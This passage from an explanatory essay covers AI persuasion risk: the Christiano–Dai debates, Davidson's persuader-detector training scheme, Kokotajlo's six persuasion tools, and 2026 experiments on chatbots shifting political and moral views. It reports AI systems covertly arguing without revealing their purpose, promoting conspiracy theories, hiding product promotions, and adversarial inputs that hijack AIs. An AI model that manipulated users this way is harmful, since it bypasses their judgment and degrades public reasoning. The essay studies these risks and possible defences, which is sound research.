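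Christiano preferred to judge messages by their effects, without guessing whether the speaker was compromised. He conceded that in the case Dai had in mind, his proposal would look much like Dai's.

Dai also fears that people will freeze their values to protect them. In a volatile world, they might write their present values into an AI as its permanent goals, or ask it to keep those values from drifting. An AI that can't tell drift from philosophical progress would block both. Its users would be safe from manipulators but stuck with any mistakes they had already made, including ones they would have corrected after good reflection.

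Shah didn't expect many people to do this, and thought it would not be terrible if a few did. Dai pointed out that people often gain status through loyalty to a cause, and that once some members had used AI to strengthen their faith, others would copy them to avoid falling behind. Shah replied that the values a group rewards can change, for example from atheism to anti-racism, so a status seeker does better to stay flexible. The incentive may depend on the group. On LessWrong, as Dai describes it, people gain status by pointing out where others haven't been careful or sceptical enough, so they have little reason to freeze their views.

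Shah and Dai also disagreed widely about how large the danger is. Shah accepted a figure of about 1 in 1,000 for existential catastrophe from AI persuasion, if the risk from failed alignment is 1 in 10. Dai thought failed alignment was between one and five times as risky as persuasion, not a hundred times. Shah's estimate was low partly because a catastrophe would require people to choose to use AI this way, defence to fail or go unused, and the damage to be severe enough to ruin the future. He also counted only catastrophes that solving persuasion alone would have prevented. He argued that a society that coordinates badly enough to succumb to persuasion would probably have succumbed to something else, in which case his estimate excludes the harm from persuasion, however large.

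### Putting off the argument

Christiano eventually realised that he had been picturing attacks on people going about their ordinary business, whereas Dai was thinking of people who try to answer hard moral questions together while some of them sabotage the effort. Christiano proposed postponing those questions until the dangerous period of rapid technological change is over, which applies his idea of decoupling to the timing of moral debate. In the meantime, people would tell their AIs not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good.

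He saw two ways this could fail. His bigger worry was that people might keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them from the consequences. He also worried that communities might stop deliberating as planned but never recover enough trust to start again.

A commenter on Christiano's essay about decoupling argued that in a sufficiently strange situation, an owner may not know what they want, and their AI can't find out without the deliberation they were trying to postpone. For example, a government can leave the ethics of digital minds for later, but if a rival starts copying such minds by the million, the government's AIs need some instruction about how to respond. Another commenter worried that mistrust might leave small groups of people who trust one another able to go on thinking, but unable to convince outsiders of anything they learned.

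### Training a defence

The researcher Tom Davidson proposed a way to make defence easier to train. One AI tries to persuade people of both true and false statements. A second AI studies which techniques the persuader uses when the statement is false, and a detector learns to flag them. People see the flags in the next round, so the persuader has to find new techniques, which the detector then learns. Developers would keep the persuader locked away and release only the detector. Davidson wanted most of the techniques to be recognisable once pointed out, such as using "important" in two slightly different senses, so that people could check the detector's work.

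This gives defenders a way to measure success, which they lack according to the fourth step, although a single flag may be weak evidence. In one of Davidson's illustrations, the detector reports that deceptive AIs use a certain technique three times as often as truthful ones. If 1 message in 100 is deceptive, that flag raises the chance that a message is deceptive to only about 3 in 100. Three independent, equally strong flags would raise it to about 1 in 5.

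One commenter objected that the research would give powerful techniques to criminals, autocrats and advertisers, and that resisting a technique might be harder to learn than using it. The same commenter suggested that humans evolved through a long arms race between deceiving others and resisting deception. If so, finding a trick that works spectacularly well on humans probably takes superhuman ability. That would be reassuring about human manipulators working alone, but much less so about very capable AIs.

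Davidson's method also needs statements whose truth the trainers already know. They can mark a claim about the boiling point of water as true or false, but they have no agreed answer to how much a chicken's suffering matters. A detector trained on factual claims might still catch a word that changes meaning during a moral argument. But it would probably miss the fault in Dai's conversation about ethics if every inference was valid and the fault lay in a moral premise.

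Forethought's interview with Dai covered, among other topics, how worried people should be about AI superpersuasion and whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophy or only to design good institutions. Christiano's deposits and liability rules rely on institutions, while Dai's proposal, which he calls "metaphilosophical paternalism", relies more on convergence. Under this proposal, AIs would support and correct people's philosophical reasoning using a true theory of what makes such reasoning sound. The long pause that Dai favours would give people time to find that theory.

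One critic doubted that people would ever agree on such a theory. Many would judge it by whether it contradicted their existing beliefs, and might be persuaded only by tactics that work equally well for falsehoods. Dai found this quite plausible. He hoped that people would find the theory attractive anyway, or that it would contradict their deepest beliefs only after it had been applied for a long time, when they might already have accepted it. If they still refused, he thought a better understanding of philosophy might at least clarify when it is right to change someone's mind against their will.

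## Kokotajlo's persuasion tools and what experiments have found since

Dai once imagined software that would take any conclusion, including a moral one, and find the arguments for it that would most convince a particular audience. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI developments, quoted this idea at the start of *Persuasion Tools* (2020), a post he labelled as speculation. He also quoted an entry from Dai's list of unusual AI disasters: "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane." Memetic warfare here means a contest between ideas that spread from person to person.

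The post, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also carries on its website, describes six kinds of persuasion tool:

- Analyzers extend the focus groups and message tests that advertisers and political campaigns already use.
- Feeders choose which news and search results people see.
- Chatbots talk to people directly. A company could build one to be engaging and later retrain it to promote an ideology.
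- Coaches advise a human persuader, using everything the persuader knows about the target.
- Drugs could make people more suggestible.
- An "Imperius Curse" is an input that makes its target agree to a request or adopt a belief. Kokotajlo expected it to work on AIs and not on people, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it.

Most of these tools already existed in weak form, and Kokotajlo thought they could become powerful before anyone built general AI. He thought they could improve a lot because many persuasion strategies only work once refined for a particular kind of target. People rarely have the time or data to do that, but software with access to millions of similar conversations would. Language models had also made it easy to measure things like a user's ideology, which gives developers something to train towards. The software could also learn constantly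 from a whole population, whereas older propagandists relied on slow and noisy signals. Dai's argument that attack is easier to train than defence relies on the same advantage in measurement.

Kokotajlo expected ideologies to use persuasion tools to win converts and strengthen the faith of existing members. Large movements would have more money and data, so their tools would be better and would improve further with use. He therefore predicted fewer and more powerful ideologies, with fewer internal splits. Public reasoning would get worse, making society worse at noticing and solving problems, including the risks of AI. Society might lose its last chance to prevent an AI takeover years before any takeover happened.

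Kokotajlo had serious doubts about this. He expected gradual progress and improving defences, with a modest overall decline in how well society reasons. He gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, and he doubted that anyone could do much to prevent it. A year later, a reviewer drew concrete predictions from the post. Kokotajlo found them reasonable but said he had about five years in mind, not two, so late 2026 is a fair time to check them.

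### Objections and corrections

Christiano saw this as a general problem rather than one about AI. In any environment some values spread more easily than others, and persuasion technology is one of many things that can change which ones do. He thought the concern should be how good people are at persuasion relative to the other skills that shape the future. If persuasive ability alone were the concern, one should also worry about education, since it makes people better at arguing. He did think AI might bring an unusually sharp change, which would call for caution.

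Kokotajlo agreed with much of this, but thought persuasion tools deserved separate attention because they make ideologies stronger and favour those whose supporters control the technology platforms. He also questioned Christiano's expectation that the values that spread best in new conditions would resemble those already common. Ideas need time to compete and adapt, and technology may change the conditions too quickly for that.

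Another commenter argued that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became "stickier", meaning harder to leave. That would still damage debate and leave fewer sources that people on different sides trust. Kokotajlo agreed and said he might have been wrong to emphasise the number of ideologies. The same commenter asked why the subtitle mentioned an AI takeover when the post mostly described people gaining power over other people. Kokotajlo called the subtitle a mistake.

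He still expected many people to use persuasion tools on themselves, to believe more firmly what they already believed. He thought even an effect of a few percentage points would matter a great deal. He had less to say about defence. When a reader asked what improvements he had in mind, he mentioned debate, Wikipedia and the way the internet keeps conversations where others can find them.

### AI against skilled persuaders

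Kokotajlo wasn't sure chatbots would ever become important persuasion tools, but researchers have since tested them more than any other kind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

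The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
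|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

The coaching resembled one of Kokotajlo's six tools. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This raised their persuasive effect by only about one point, which could be due to chance. Kokotajlo's coach would also suggest lines during the conversation, but the experiment didn't test that.

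The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of such claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

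Kokotajlo had instead pictured software that learns which sequence of moves works on a certain kind of person, so the experiment doesn't show what such training could add. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, allows the release of only a few transcripts, partly because transcripts that record how much each person was persuaded could help someone train a more persuasive model.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

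### Does the truth have an advantage?

Kokotajlo doubted the hopeful scenario in which every side has powerful argument-making software and the side that is right tends to win. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were barely more likely to suspect lies when a larger share of the claims was false.

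An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested eight persuasion strategies. Supplying information worked best, but it can make the chatbot less accurate. A person quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* explained that a chatbot that needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones.

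In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing against the theory. People it had persuaded to believe the theory rated it as more informative and collaborative.

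Developers can change this to some extent. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. But a propagandist who controlled the model would have no reason to keep these safeguards.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. The distinction is useful, but people can reject bad reasons only if they recognise them. The persuasive but mistaken moral argument that Dai worries about might count as persuasion in Simon's sense, since the AI hides nothing and may believe the argument itself.

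### How long effects last and how far they reach

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had found that 36–42% of AI's persuasive effect remained after one month. A single conversation therefore seems to lose most of its influence within weeks, but a small effect may last for months.

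The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But the conversations that change opinions most aren't always the ones that change behaviour, so a shift on a rating scale is a poor guide to what someone will do.

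In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to covert manipulation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that, without revealing its purpose, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

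This is good evidence against the idea that a slanted chatbot can easily change its users' politics in passing. But the result may partly reflect how rarely people discuss economic policy with a chatbot, whereas they often ask for advice about their relationships and their lives. Covert influence may also work better on someone who is using the chatbot to make a choice. In one shopping experiment, participants picked an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted certain titles. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide the promotion, participants detected it less than 10% of the time.

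Getting people to listen is also difficult in elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterms that had AI chatbots text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if each of those who replied had moved by the roughly 13 points seen in the laboratory, the average shift across everyone targeted would have been about 0.2 points.

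Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He points out that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then underperformed their polls. But AI-generated advertisements don't test how well an AI persuades in conversation, and many other things affect elections. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that current systems probably don't outperform professionals outside the lab, but stresses how hard this is to know. Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, shaping preferences and inventing new ideologies, which a 14-minute conversation about policy can't measure.

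### Do believers become more committed?

Kokotajlo's forecast of stronger ideologies requires persuasion tools to work on people who already agree. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that AI could make them more confident.

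This counts against both Kokotajlo's original forecast and the commenter's revision of it, because a tool that mostly creates doubt should make ideologies easier to leave. But besides talking to its members, a movement can spend years controlling their news, praising their loyalty and surrounding them with friends who agree. Nobody has tested the effect of all this in an experiment, and it would be hard to do so ethically.

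### Experiments on moral views

A person who learns something new about rents may change their opinion about housing policy without changing their values. Two experiments in 2026 came closer to what worries Dai.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed the dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued that people must follow moral rules, and the other that they should do whatever produces the most well-being. Each chatbot moved people towards the principle it argued for without weakening their attachment to the other principle. Straight after the discussions, the groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in attachment to rules and about 1.0 in attachment to good consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still about 0.5 and 0.7.

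Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers instead of adopting a principle. Memory is less likely to be the whole explanation because, in a second experiment, the change also affected how people evaluated social and political policies.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral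 chatbot hardly changed.

Some of the change may have happened without the chatbot's influence, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, which is also the direction the chatbot pushed. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this, because ratings there averaged close to the midpoint and had less room to drift in one direction. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also concluded that participants hadn't noticed the influence, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader.

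Both experiments show value drift in a direction set by the researchers' instructions. Whether the drift was also corruption depends on whether participants would keep their new views after good reflection. A simple first test would be to let each of Lyu's groups talk to the other chatbot and see where their views settled. Two weeks is a short time, given how much the effects on policy opinions faded over several months.

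### Warnings and other defences

Knowing that an AI wants to persuade them may not protect people much. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, researchers told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Those participants' belief in the theories still fell by about 9 points. The warning made no detectable difference, though the margin of error is wide enough that it could have reduced the effect by several points.

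Giving people a reason to distrust the AI may work better. In a US survey experiment with 2,144 people, the most effective warning about bias in ChatGPT reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a brief intervention gave some protection. But a general warning applies to good arguments as well as bad ones. ChatGPT was arguing for the mainstream academic view of economic policies in the first experiment, so the warning may have kept some people from correcting a mistake.

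Corrections are more selective. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. Like Davidson's training method, this depends on someone already knowing the right answer. The correction also came after the AI had influenced people, whereas Christiano's filter would warn them before they read a message. None of these experiments gave participants an AI to advise them while another AI tried to change their minds.
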